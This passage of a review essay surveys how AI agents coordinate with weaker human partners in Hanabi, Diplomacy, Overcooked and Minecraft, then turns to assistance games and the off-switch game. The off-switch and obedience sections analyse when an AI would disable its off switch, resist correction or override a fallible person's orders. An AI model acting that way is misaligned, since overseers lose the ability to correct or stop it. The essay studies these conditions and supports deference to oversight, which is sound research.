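People like these agents as well. In Siu, Peña and colleagues' *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people each played with two of eight bots. Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, so the earlier preference for SmartBot did not reflect a general dislike of learned partners. The team's score predicted these ratings only weakly. Obvious blunders seemed to matter a good deal. Of the bots' card plays that people flagged as questionable, 43% involved a card already known to be unplayable.

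Designers can describe conventions to language models in words, but two models may still apply the same convention differently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small game of Hanabi in which Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1" to get GPT 5.2 to play a red 1. The hint also pointed to a useless duplicate that Gemini had hinted before, so it relied on GPT 5.2 inferring that the newly hinted card was the one to play. GPT 5.2 instead treated both cards as useful, as a common human convention implies, and played the older one. The pair had only one life, so the mistake ended the game.

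Later models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had frontier models write a Hanabi-playing program, test it in self-play and revise it. When the researchers supplied a written description of the basic conventions used on hanab.live, the resulting programs played better with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows those conventions, than earlier methods had. The researchers then trained an agent by self-play while steering it towards the moves the program would choose. This hybrid achieved the best scores yet with both Will-Hanabi and the human proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues.

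The hybrid supports a modified version of Carroll and colleagues' view: the AI still benefits from information about its partners, but a page of instructions can supply some of what once took thousands of recorded games. This works for conventions that people have written down, but there is no written guide to the mistakes a tired beginner will make. Chirra and colleagues also tested their agents with bots instead of live players. Researchers still run studies with people. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with another person and with two artificial agents, but the aim was to develop questionnaires about cooperation.

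### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation and competition. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An attack often succeeds only if another unit supports it. That unit may belong to another player, and the two orders have to match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to guess which attack an ally will support.

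In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is purely competitive, DORA decisively beat top human players. In the seven-player game, they put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human data. DORA got 11% of the points, less than an equal share of 14.3%. A lone SearchBot among six DORAs got 1.1%.

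The agents were incompatible because they had settled into different ways of coordinating, not because DORA was a weak player or the others were too weak to cooperate with. Two DORAs from separate training runs were just as incompatible, each scoring between 3% and 8% when it played with six copies of the other.

The remedy is to penalise an agent for departing from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced the method, and Bakhtin and colleagues built it into self-play training the following year. Instead of maximising its expected reward u alone, the agent maximises

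u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)].

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and τ(a) is the probability that a clone of human players would take it. The sum runs over all available actions. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when the agent favours moves that people hardly ever make. The number λ sets how heavily the agent is penalised for differing from the clone. At zero, only the reward counts, and at very high values the agent copies people.

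For example, suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. If λ is 0.1, the best compromise is to play B about 23% of the time. If λ is 0.01, the agent almost always plays B. The agent therefore gives up a human habit only when the gain is large relative to λ.

Bakhtin and colleagues used this method to train Diplodocus. During planning, it models the other players as a mixture of types, some who stick closely to human habits and others who pursue reward. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it predicts humanlike play from others without being bound to play that way itself. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one AI and six people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA came 32nd, with an average score of 13%.

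A third agent, BRBot, came sixth. It is the closest equivalent to Carroll and colleagues' clone-trained cook, because it learned to do as well as possible against a straightforward clone of human players. It averaged 23%, compared with 26% and 27% for the two versions of Diplodocus, a difference too small to be conclusive. But in a larger set of games among AI agents, BRBot scored 18% and Diplodocus 28% to 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to clones making very bad moves more often than people do, so that an agent that trains only against a clone learns to rely on mistakes that real people won't make.

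## The view that broad training is enough

Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents trained by self-play fail with people because their training included no people or models of people. A simpler explanation is that these agents had practised with only one kind of partner in one kitchen. On this view, a partner is just another part of the environment. An engineer who wants a robot to walk on slippery floors trains it on many different floors and doesn't need a theory of slipping. Similarly, designers who want an AI to cope with clumsy partners should train it with many partners in many situations, keeping the reward the same. They don't need recordings of people or a theory of human error.

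The mathematics supports the comparison. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that situation s leads to situation s′ when the AI takes action a and its partner takes action b. If the partner follows a fixed policy p, the AI faces a world with the rule

T_p(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over everything the partner might do. The partner no longer appears as a separate agent, so any method for learning to act in an uncertain world will apply. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, describe training in these terms, with a further average over a population of partners.

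### The same reward, averaged over more

Let S(π, p; m) be the expected total reward, E[ Σ R(s, a, b) ], when an AI with policy π works with partner p on task m, such as cooking in a particular kitchen.

Four training methods differ only in what they average this quantity over.

| Method | What the AI's policy π maximises |
|---|---|
| Self-play | S(π, π; m₀) |
| Partner training | the average of S(π, p; m₀) over partners p in P |
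| Cross-environment training | the average of S(π, π; m) over tasks m in M |
| Combined training | the average of S(π, p; m) over both |

Here m₀ is a single task, P is a collection of partners and M is a collection of tasks. The reward R is the same in every row. Carroll and colleagues' clone-trained cook also fits the table as partner training with a single human clone in P, so the disagreement with them is mostly about where the partners should come from.

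An AI can score well on average and still do poorly with some partners. In the small cooperative game, a risky branch yields 8 − 7e on average, where e is the partner's error rate, and a safe branch yields 5. Suppose that 80% of the training partners err 10% of the time and the rest err 60% of the time. The overall error rate is 20%, so an AI that cannot tell its partners apart should always take the risky branch, for an average of 6.6. With the weak partners, it gets only 3.8. An AI that recognises weak partners from earlier games can take the safe branch with them, which raises its overall average to 6.84. Ordinary training therefore rewards an AI for working out how good its partner is, if it can remember what the partner has done.

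### Half-trained copies as weak partners

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) is a simple form of partner training. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play in *Overcooked*. The agents differed only in the random numbers their networks started with, which can be enough to produce different conventions. The researchers saved a copy of each agent before training, when it earned half of its final reward, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies.

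Self-play produces the earlier copies anyway, so using them as weak partners requires no extra training. The copies are also frozen and can no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested how much the earlier copies mattered by training another agent with only the 32 finished copies. The table gives the average number of soups each team delivered per game.

| Partner in the test | FCP | FCP without the earlier copies |
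|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Variety in skill mattered more than the number of agents. When FCP trained with just four self-play agents and copies saved earlier in their training, it delivered 8.4 soups with the human clone, far more than the version that practised with 32 fully trained agents. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 barely helped.

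Strouse and colleagues' analysis of real games suggests why half-trained networks can stand in for people here, even though weakened chess engines do not play like weak people. People stood still much of the time. A finished self-play agent never meets a partner like that in training, but an FCP agent does. The half-trained copies needed only to share this sort of feature with people, not to imitate them closely.

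In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents. Teams with FCP delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one that was trained with a human clone using Carroll and colleagues' method. People also preferred FCP to the clone-trained agent, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, FCP used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

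This result is weaker evidence against Carroll and colleagues' view than it looks. The clone-trained agent learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues had recorded 12 to 17. In Hanabi too, a human clone was the better training partner only when it was built from a large set of games. Strouse and colleagues showed that broad training beats training with a model of people built from very little data. None of the five 2026 studies described below repeated the comparison with real people.

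### One partner in many kitchens

FCP still trains an agent on one kitchen at a time. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single agent that practises only with itself, but in a new kitchen each time. They call this method Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC).

A small game shows why broad training might help with new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the reverse. Such a rule is no longer useful if the squares and starting positions change every game. CEC agents from separate training runs scored 0.93 together on a layout they had never seen, where perfect adaptation would have scored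 about 0.96.

For *Overcooked*, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters the pots, onions, plates and serving points, and sometimes rotates the result. They excluded the five standard kitchens from training. FCP and E3T both scored zero on 100 new kitchens from the generator. E3T is a strong method that trains in one kitchen with a partially random partner and learns to predict the partner's actions. Agents trained in one kitchen seem to learn routes to particular squares instead of how to do the job.

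Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. CEC outscored FCP, although FCP had trained in those kitchens and CEC had not. CEC scored lower than E3T, but people rated CEC and a version of it with extra practice in the test kitchen as the best partners, and CEC had the fewest collisions with them. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC scored lower partly because it adapted to people even when their strategy was poor.

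However, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, got weaker results with CEC. When they paired agents from separate training runs of the same method, CEC scored about half as much as FCP in Counter Circuit (52 against 107) and well below it in Forced Coordination (81 against 140). The two methods scored about the same in the other two kitchens they report.

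One of Jha and colleagues' own tests also suggests a limit to broad training. They added two pink squares to the small game, so that the agents could earn the reward on either colour but had to choose the same one. CEC's score fell from 0.93 to 0.40. They call the reduction slight, but CEC lost more than half of its score once the agents had to agree on something that the layout did not determine.

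### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues tried to add varied partners by training E3T agents across many kitchens. These agents scored 28 in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for plain CEC. The researchers attributed the low score to the noise from varying partners and kitchens at once, and thought that larger networks and longer training might help.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combined the two kinds of diversity. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), has two stages. The first trains several agents by self-play across generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late copies of each, as FCP does. The second freezes six of these agents, with all their copies, and trains a new agent to work with them, again across generated kitchens.

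The new agent has an extra task, which is to predict what will happen next. One part of its network compresses everything it has seen so far in the game into a list of numbers, z. Another part uses z and the agent's own next action to predict the next situation. Training maximises

J − λL,

where J is the combined objective from the table, L is the prediction error and λ sets how much that error counts. The next situation depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent can predict well only if z contains information about the partner. Scores between separately trained agents fell when the researchers removed this task.

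A foraging game tested whether the varied partners were necessary. The game has two goals, and two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same one and stay there. CEC handled new goal positions well with a familiar partner, but with an unfamiliar partner it scored only about half as much as CECP. Varied environments alone had not stopped agents from forming private conventions. This is unsurprising for a convention like "meet at the higher goal", which works almost wherever the goals are, so moving them gives an agent little reason to abandon it.

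In the human study, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents in one of two standard kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher on average than FCP, CEC and three other methods. People also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. But the six did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study. The kitchens were also not entirely new to CECP, because the generator builds its training kitchens from the same walls.

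The most interesting result is that z appears to carry some information about a partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess from z whether CECP's partner was an early, middle or late copy. Its guesses were better than chance and improved during the game. The same method did not work on the internal state of a CEC agent. When they applied the classifier to games with people, the people it labelled as late copies reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, although the labels matched reported experience only loosely.

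CECP also acted on this information. In one situation, it holds an onion while the top pot needs one more and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot and rely on the partner to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the top pot and completes that soup itself. Nobody programmed the AI to choose between the risky and safe branches this way, which is good evidence that ordinary training can teach an AI to allow for a partner's weakness without a special theory.

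However, the allowance is crude. Zhang and colleagues found that z captures a partner's general level rather than that partner's intentions. CECP also predicted people's movements less accurately in low-scoring games. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because skilled people are easier to predict. If so, the predictions are worst for the partners who most need help. But better predictions may also have helped teams score more.

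### When the partner is outside the range

Ahmad and colleagues trained an agent with early, middle and final copies of self-play agents, then tested it with unfamiliar partners. It scored 12% to 28% lower with a clone of human play than with new agents made in the same way as its training partners. The researchers attribute the drop to defects in the clone, which sometimes stalls. With 24 real people, the agent still outscored an earlier method in all five kitchens, so partners outside the training range do not necessarily cause it to fail.

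The losses can be much larger when there are many possible conventions. Kang and colleagues used a game in which four agents must reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. FCP agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with agents from other training runs. Training partners from a few dozen runs evidently do not prepare an agent for everything a new partner might do.

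To address this, Kang and colleagues create practice partners that are awkward in specific ways. They subtract a penalty from a partner's reward when it enters or comes near a chosen situation, such as standing in a certain part of the kitchen. The partner still has to cook, so it learns a detour. The main agent receives the ordinary reward and trains with both these partners and copies of itself. It scored 957 with unfamiliar agents in the four-destination game. In a study with 40 people, it outscored six other methods, including FCP, E3T and CEC, in all five kitchens. A competent partner that takes strange routes may represent many people better than a half-trained network does.

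Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that widening the range of training partners is not enough, because no set of simulated partners can cover human behaviour, and an agent trained to get along with all of them may become too passive to keep good teamwork going. They change the self-play reward by adding a bonus when the team's play comes to resemble that of high-scoring teams from training. They tested the method with ten people who each worked with one AI, and ten pairs who worked with an AI as a third cook. It scored significantly higher than both rival methods in two of the six settings. In one kitchen with three cooks, all the learned agents did worse than a simple hand-designed strategy.

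An alternative is for the agent to learn about its partner after training ends. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, built an agent that chooses actions using a record of its last five games with a partner. Thirty-six people played eight consecutive games with each of four agents. CooT's agent had the highest average score (63.5, compared with 53.0 for the next best), and half of the participants chose it as their favourite. When the researchers swapped one simulated partner for another with different habits, the agent needed up to six games to recover. That is fast for a learning system, but too slow when the partner is a driver who takes over once in an emergency.

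### Who chooses the range

In each of these studies, the researchers decided what counted as a partner. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their training partners by hand and that their biases could affect the resulting agent. They also used three copies of each agent, which meant that a third of the training partners were untrained networks. Such proportions can affect which plan an AI follows. In the example with two error rates, an AI that cannot tell its partners apart switches to the safe branch only when weak partners make up more than about 66% of the population. Below that share, it follows the plan that suits the stronger partners.

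Human data can also influence the choice indirectly. Strouse and colleagues trained FCP without human data, but they chose 32 self-play agents after measuring how populations of different sizes did with a clone of human players. Designers without such a clone would have to guess how wide a range is enough.

Some kinds of partner are missing from the range. FCP and CECP train the AI with frozen partners, but people learn during a game and change how they play in response to the AI. No cook in *Overcooked* can tell the AI that it is doing the wrong thing or switch it off, so these experiments provide no evidence about partners who supervise the AI.

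Strouse and colleagues also note that their method needs a known, fixed reward and does not guarantee that the agent will respect its partner's preferences or welfare. In Jha and colleagues' study, people gave their highest ratings to agents that scored lower than E3T, so even in a cooking game the reward left out something people cared about. Training with more partners in more kitchens cannot correct this, because the reward, R, is the same in all four objectives.

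## The view that the AI should stay uncertain about the goal

An AI can predict its partner perfectly and still do harm if its reward is wrong. Computer scientists Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore object to giving an AI a fixed reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out their position as three principles. The AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

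### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a formal model, now usually called an assistance game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act, assumes the actions are good, and works out what reward would explain them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using that method alone. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring coffee to the person. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

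An assistance game has the same situations s, actions a and b, and rule T for what happens next as the models described earlier, with the person as the AI's partner. It adds three things:

- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward R(s, a, b; θ) that depends on which goal is the real one
- a probability distribution over the starting situation and the goal
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

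Chance selects the goal at the start. The person sees it and the AI does not. Both then act, watch each other, and receive the same reward. The solution is the pair of policies that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ R(s, a, b; θ) ],

where t counts the steps and the AI's choices can depend only on what it has observed. This is a common-payoff game in which one player does not know the payoff, so the person has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to learn.

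In one of their examples, a person and an AI make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But after seeing two staples, the AI would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the AI can tell that her preference is weak and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes herself but gains 4.1 on the items the AI makes.

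Her choice is good teaching, though it would look like a small mistake if judged in isolation. However, the calculation assumes that the AI reads her choice as she intends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the best pair of policies is what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly beforehand. Real partners have not coordinated this way, and can misread each other's signals as strangers do in Hanabi.

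### A partner who prefers tomatoes

A cooking game shows what can go wrong when an AI takes the goal for granted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adds a kitchen to *Overcooked* where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the quicker way to score. When the researchers used Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an AI with finished and half-trained copies of self-play agents, all of those partners had learned to make only onion soup.

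Suppose a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup. The AI ignores this and adds an onion to the pot. The mixed soup is worth nothing, which spoils the person's plan and lowers the AI's own score too. More partners of the same kind would not have helped, since they all pursued the same reward.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives some practice partners a different reward, which the AI cannot see:

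R_w(s, a, b) = w · φ(s, a, b).

Here φ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and w is a list of weights for how much the partner likes or dislikes each one. The researchers drew the weights at random, trained a partner for each set, and discarded partners whose behaviour was too similar. They then trained the final AI with a mix of the remaining partners and ordinary self-play partners.

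The table compares HSP with Fictitious Co-Play and two related methods in the tomato kitchen. The placements are what the AI added to a pot that already held some tomatoes, averaged over games with real people.

| | Three earlier methods | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a scripted partner that only adds tomatoes | 15.6 to 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Wrong ingredients added | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes correctly added | 0 | 1.41 |
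| Score with people who preferred onions | 325.1 to 343.7 | 340.3 |

The study had 60 participants, split across five kitchens. When they played freely, they ranked HSP as the most helpful partner by a clear margin. In two of the simpler kitchens, which had only onions, HSP scored about the same as the other methods.

HSP is not a full assistance game, because the final AI still maximises the game's own score. The AI helps with tomato soup because the soup earns points. If the soup earned none, the same training would give the AI no reason to help. The designers also have to list the events that people might care about, and training will miss any preference that the list cannot express.

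Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a sensible choice. This is useful for producing practice partners, but it is a problem for an AI that has to infer a person's goal from her play, because some hidden reward will fit her blunders too.

### When a mistake looks like a preference

The novice cook who keeps fetching plates too early may want soup quickly and be bad at timing, or she may like having plates. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observation alone cannot settle such questions, even if the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

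They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour: p(R) = π. The planner contains all of her skill, biases and bad habits. The AI sees only π and has to recover both R and p. For any reward whatever, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour. The cook's behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

| What the cook wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
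| To deliver soup quickly | Fairly well, but she fetches plates too early |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To delay the soup | So badly that she usually achieves the opposite |

The four descriptions call for very different help. An AI that believed the last one would get in her way.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output the explanation. The second and third descriptions need little more than a record of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth is barely longer than the first, because it only reverses the first's reward and planner. The first also has to specify when the cook errs and by how much, and real biases involve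 a lot of such detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than its rivals, and they support this with qualitative arguments. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is short. But even without the conjecture, we cannot use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite.

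Armstrong and Mindermann say that this is "no reason for despair". People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. Designers could build in similar assumptions, which the two researchers call normative. One early attempt they cite assumes that people are roughly rational and then adjusts the planner to fit their systematic errors.

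A bad assumption about errors can quickly mislead an AI. Suppose an AI starts out 95% sure that the cook wants fast soup and 5% sure that she likes plates. It expects a cook who likes plates to fetch them early 80% of the time, and one who wants fast soup to do so 20% of the time. After three early plates, it is 77% sure that she likes plates. If it had assumed, correctly, that beginners who want fast soup fetch plates early 70% of the time, the same three observations would have raised that probability only from 5% to 7%. An AI that learns goals from behaviour therefore still needs the realistic models of human error that Carroll and colleagues recommend.

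Researchers can build such models by telling participants what to make and recording how they go about it. The researchers then know the reward and only have to learn the planner. This avoids the impossibility result by assuming that participants adopt the goal they are given. The models are also useful only if people make similar mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

### Learning the goal in Minecraft

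*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in the building game Minecraft. A person and an AI build a house together, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

With a standard reinforcement-learning method, the AI learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the AI's action.

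To train the AI, the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight simulations with the recordings. Programs trained to build as well as possible completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Simple clones predicted people's next actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they completed only about 9%. A clone combined with planning, the method Jacob and colleagues applied to Diplomacy, completed 26%.

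An AI trained with this last kind of partner reduced the number of blocks the simulated person had to place or break from 245 to 179. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the AI's help than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The AI also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the AI removed the others.

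This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than anyone had tried. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the participants were copying a blueprint they could see, and the game had no off switch. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, training language models in the same way, with a simulated user whose task the assistant does not know and a second model that checks whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then gain nothing by merely convincing the user that it had succeeded.

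Solving assistance games exactly remains hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method that no longer assumes the human is rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for games in which the AI can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers partners who interact repeatedly. Its efficient algorithms approach at least 63% of the reward of the best pair of policies, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant could do better on a particular task.

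### The off switch and a fallible person

The main safety argument for uncertainty about the goal is that it gives an AI a reason to accept correction. An AI with a fixed reward cannot collect that reward once someone has switched it off, so it may have a reason to disable the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI with three options. It can act at once and bypass the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

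If the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. She stops the action only when it would be bad for her, and the AI is trying to do what is good for her. If the AI is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better.

People do err, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. A small calculation shows where the argument fails. Suppose that the AI's action is worth +10 with probability p, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The person wrongly forbids a good action or wrongly allows a bad one with probability e. Acting at once is worth, on average,

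10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If the AI defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Deferring is therefore better only when e is below 1 − p.

| AI's confidence (p) | Person's error rate (e) | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5% | 8 | 8.5 |
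| 90% | 20% | 8 | 7 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

Since the AI's chance of being wrong is 1 − p, the AI has a reason to defer only to someone who errs less often than that. As an AI grows more confident, fewer people qualify. This is a serious problem for mixed-skill interaction, where the person usually errs more than the AI. The problem is smaller when the question is what the person wants, because a poor driver can still know where she wants to go. It is worst when judging an action takes the skill that the person lacks.

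Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar result for an AI whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the AI's best guess. As the AI becomes certain, σ approaches zero and only the cost of being overruled remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the person's rationality is limited, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

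Designers cannot solve this just by making the AI more uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an AI that is too unsure asks too often to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that an AI with other ways to learn about the goal might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide what to do.

Higher stakes do more to favour deference. In the table, a bad action does only as much harm as a good one does good. If a bad action lost 500 points instead of 10, an AI that was 99% confident should defer to anyone who errs less than about a third of the time, compared with 1% in the original game. But this helps only if the AI recognises how bad the outcome could be.

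### Why an AI might defer to a weaker person anyway

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines an AI that receives an order in each round and can obey or do something else. In the paper's first results, if the person sometimes gives bad orders and the AI has an accurate model of her, it does better by inferring what she wants than by following her orders literally. The worse her orders, the more the AI eventually gains by using its own judgement, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

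The conclusion can reverse if the AI's model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, an AI that considers only speed and cost will interpret an order to take a slow, quiet street as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, an AI with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An AI with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

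They also propose a test in which the AI obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its own reasoning, based on a single order, would have led it to obey that order. If it would not nearly always have obeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when no features were missing. They advise designers to err on the side of obedience until the models are better. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that operators sometimes should not accept an autonomous machine's refusal, because such machines are sometimes wrong.

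The off-switch calculation has a related weakness, because p is only the AI's own estimate that its action is good. Suppose an AI is 99% confident but its actions are good only 80% of the time, while the person errs 5% of the time. The AI acts at once because it expects 9.8 points from acting and 9.4 from deferring. Acting actually scores 6 on average, and deferring would have scored 7.5. Telling the AI to allow for overconfidence may not be enough, since it can also misjudge how overconfident it is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an objection by Carey that an AI with wrong starting beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction while following the assistance game exactly.

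Designers could instead train an AI to defer without making deference depend on its own estimate. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Paul Christiano the idea that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI and the person each know something that the other does not. But if the AI asks about every proposal, she cannot tell from its requests which ones are dangerous, and she may shut down good proposals along with bad ones.

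Anthropic trains its Claude models to prioritize human oversight. In January 2026 it published a constitution for the models, which it uses in training. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, rank support for appropriate human oversight above Claude's other ethical values for the current period of AI development. They want Claude not to undermine that oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". They don't want this to depend on Claude accepting their argument, so they ask it to value this kind of safety for its own sake.

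They argue that people cannot yet verify whether a model's values and judgement deserve trust. Deferring loses little if the model is trustworthy and may prevent a disaster if it is not. In the off-switch example, with a person who errs 5% of the time, deferring lowers the score of an AI that is rightly 99% confident by 0.4 points but raises the overconfident AI's score by 1.5 points. A designer who cannot tell the two apart should make both defer if there is more than about a 21% chance that the AI is the overconfident one. The designer makes this calculation once, and the AI does not get to redo it whenever it is confident.

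The priority is narrower than obedience. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid being stopped or retrained. The priority mainly protects Anthropic's official decisions, so it does not require Claude to follow every user who is worse at a task than Claude is. Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, Claude does not have to propose each action and wait for approval, as long as it does not interfere with being switched off.

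Training may not reliably produce this behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* warns that results may differ from what was intended, and that methods that work now might fail with more capable models. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter objects to combining deference with complicated values. The commenter argues that if an AI's only aim were to follow instructions, any refusal to cooperate would clearly show that something had gone wrong. When an AI also has ethical views of its own, its developers may not be able to tell a principled refusal from a failure of training.

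## The view that the weaker partner should be taken out

The first three views keep the weaker partner in the task and disagree about how the AI should allow for her. The fourth view is that she should often be taken out. If the AI does better alone than the pair does, removing her improves the result, and designers no longer have to predict her mistakes or plan a safe handoff. For example, Claude Opus solved more software tasks alone than when Claude Haiku had started them, and a driverless car never has to hand control to a driver who is watching a video.

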